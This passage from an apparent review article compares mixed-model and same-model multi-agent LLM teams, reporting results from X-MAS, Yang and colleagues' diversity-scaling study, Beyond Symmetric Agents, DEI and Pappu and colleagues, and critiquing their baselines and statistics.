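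The researchers then took four team designs, kept their structure and prompts, and assigned each role to a model that had done well at that job. They chose from two general models, a coding model and a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. The table gives average accuracy over five subjects. The middle column shows results for copies of whichever model did best on each subject.

| Team design | Best single choice of copies | Best copies for each subject | Chosen mix |
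|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse | 63.7% | 63.7% | 66.1% |
| Debate | 64.3% | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| DyLAN | 62.7% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| X-MAS-Proto | 60.1% | 62.4% | 65.8% |

The chosen mix still leads the middle column by 1.8 to 3.5 points, so using the right model for each subject explains only part of its gain. Mathematics contributed most, with gains of 3.2 to 8.4 points over the best copies. A team made only of the mathematics model scored 79.2% on that subject in a debate but no more than 10.4% in the other three designs, probably because the model couldn't plan or evaluate in the required format. In the mix, it could work as a solver while general models filled the other roles.

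For mathematics, Ye and colleagues also tried five ways of assigning models to roles, chosen without test results. Three scored slightly higher than the best team of copies, one scored slightly lower, and one scored only 24.8%. Using different models therefore helped little by itself in this structure, and which model filled each role mattered more.

A second experiment combined a chat model, Qwen2.5-72B, with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In the X-MAS-Proto design, the mix scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, against 23.3% for copies of the chat model and 0% for copies of the reasoning model. But the reasoning model answered 79.0% of the mathematics questions correctly when asked directly, so the 0% reflects a failure of the team. A single call to that model would have been a much better baseline.

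The descriptions of the teams also make some results hard to interpret. In the debate design, the appendix lists the reasoning model in both roles for AIME, which would make the "mixed" team a team of copies. Yet it solved 17 of the 30 problems, while the team labeled as copies solved 8. Either the list is wrong or something other than the mix of models caused the difference. The first experiment has a similar case, with a gap of 6.4 points on science questions, which is larger than the average gains in the table.

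*X-MAS* does not test majority voting or longer reasoning by the best member. It therefore shows that chosen mixes of models beat the best team of copies, but not whether they beat the best member at equal budget.

### Two different models against sixteen copies

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, report that two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on seven tests, with teams of 2 to 16 agents that either voted or debated for four rounds. The table shows the average accuracy of the teams that voted.

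| | Agents needed to match sixteen copies (accuracy) | Best score at any team size |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 16 agents (65.3%) | 65.5% |
| Copies with different personas | 8 agents (65.4%) | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 agents (67.3%) | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 agents (67.7%) | 76.9% |

The figures for copies are averages over the three models, so the table compares mixed teams with their average member. The result for two agents can also be explained more simply by the choice of models, since a team of two leaves out at least one of the three, and leaving out the weakest raises the average by itself. A vote between two agents can't correct errors, because it ends in a tie whenever they disagree. Unless ties go to the stronger agent, the vote's expected accuracy is no higher than the average of the two.

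Yang and colleagues compare the mix with the best single model only on Formal Logic, a 126-question test. The next table gives results for teams with personas. At each team size, the best single model is whichever of the three scored highest.

| Agents | Vote, best single model | Vote, mix | Debate, best single model | Debate, mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 48.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 54.0% | 52.4% | 44.4% | 53.2% |
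| 8 | 52.4% | 55.6% | 38.9% | 53.2% |
| 12 | 54.0% | 57.9% | 42.9% | 54.8% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 54.0% | 46.8% | 51.6% |

In debates, the mix leads by up to 14.3 points, which the researchers take as evidence of synergy. But teams of a single model scored much lower when they debated than when they voted. When the agents vote, the mix answers between two fewer and five more questions correctly than the single-model teams. A vote among four copies of one model scores 54.0%, beating a four-agent mixed debate that makes four times as many calls. With the same number of calls, the mix may do slightly better than its best member, but 126 questions are too few to establish this.

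Without personas, the mixed vote beat the best single model by about 4 to 6 points in teams of four or more. Personas therefore gave copies of one model some of the variety that the mix provided.

The paper's theory uses the idea of effective channels, meaning independent sources of evidence about the answer. If each channel reveals any missing piece of evidence with probability α, then K channels are expected to recover at least a share

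1 − (1 − α)ᴷ

of what there is to know. With α = 0.3, two channels recover 51% and four recover 76%. This explains why each new agent adds less than the last. It doesn't show that different models provide more channels than copies do, which has to come from measurements.

To estimate K, Yang and colleagues apply the Vendi score formula, described earlier, to the agents' full written reasoning. On the ARC science questions, giving the agents personas raised the estimate from 1.20 to 1.35 but the vote's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Using different models raised the estimate less, to 1.25, but increased accuracy by 2.5 points. Evidently, texts can differ a lot in wording and approach without containing more useful knowledge. Diversity among correct answers predicted accuracy better, but it can only be computed with the answer key, and it tends to rise with the number of agents that are right.

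The check with GPT-5-mini is hard to interpret. Without personas, teams of this model scored between 0% and 6% on Formal Logic, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. With personas, they scored 35% to 55%, but the improvement probably came more from fixing the answer format than from diversity.

### Later tests that separate debate from diversity

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) makes the comparison that Zhang and colleagues' mixed debates lacked. It tests 230 mixed teams of small models on mathematics, GSM8K, MMLU and common-sense questions. The main test compares a three-round debate among three models, which takes nine answers, with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same models in the same proportions.

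Overall, debate did not beat the vote. It did worst in teams that contained two copies of a strong model, where it lost 2.7 points, and about equalled the vote in teams of four different models. It clearly won only in teams with duplicated weak models, by 2.8 points on MMLU. Pooling votes from several models did beat the best single model by a substantial margin, so the teams' benefit came from combining different models' answers rather than from discussion. A stricter test would compare the pooled vote with a vote over the same number of answers from the best model.

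A result from evolutionary search is more favourable to mixing models. *DEI* (2026) used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which short programs try to disable each other in a shared memory. It compared four searches of 62 rounds each, which exchanged their best programs, with one search of 250 rounds, so the total number of calls was almost equal. Groups that used four different models found a better and more varied collection of programs than same-model groups, which also beat the single search. Part of this advantage comes from the score, which rewards variety as well as quality. But the mixed groups' programs also did better against opponents not used in the search.

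The self-organising teams of Pappu and colleagues also did better when they combined different models. Teams made of copies of one model did worse than a single model given about the same compute, as in most of Tran and Kiela's tests. Pappu and colleagues' teams beat the single model only when their members were different models.
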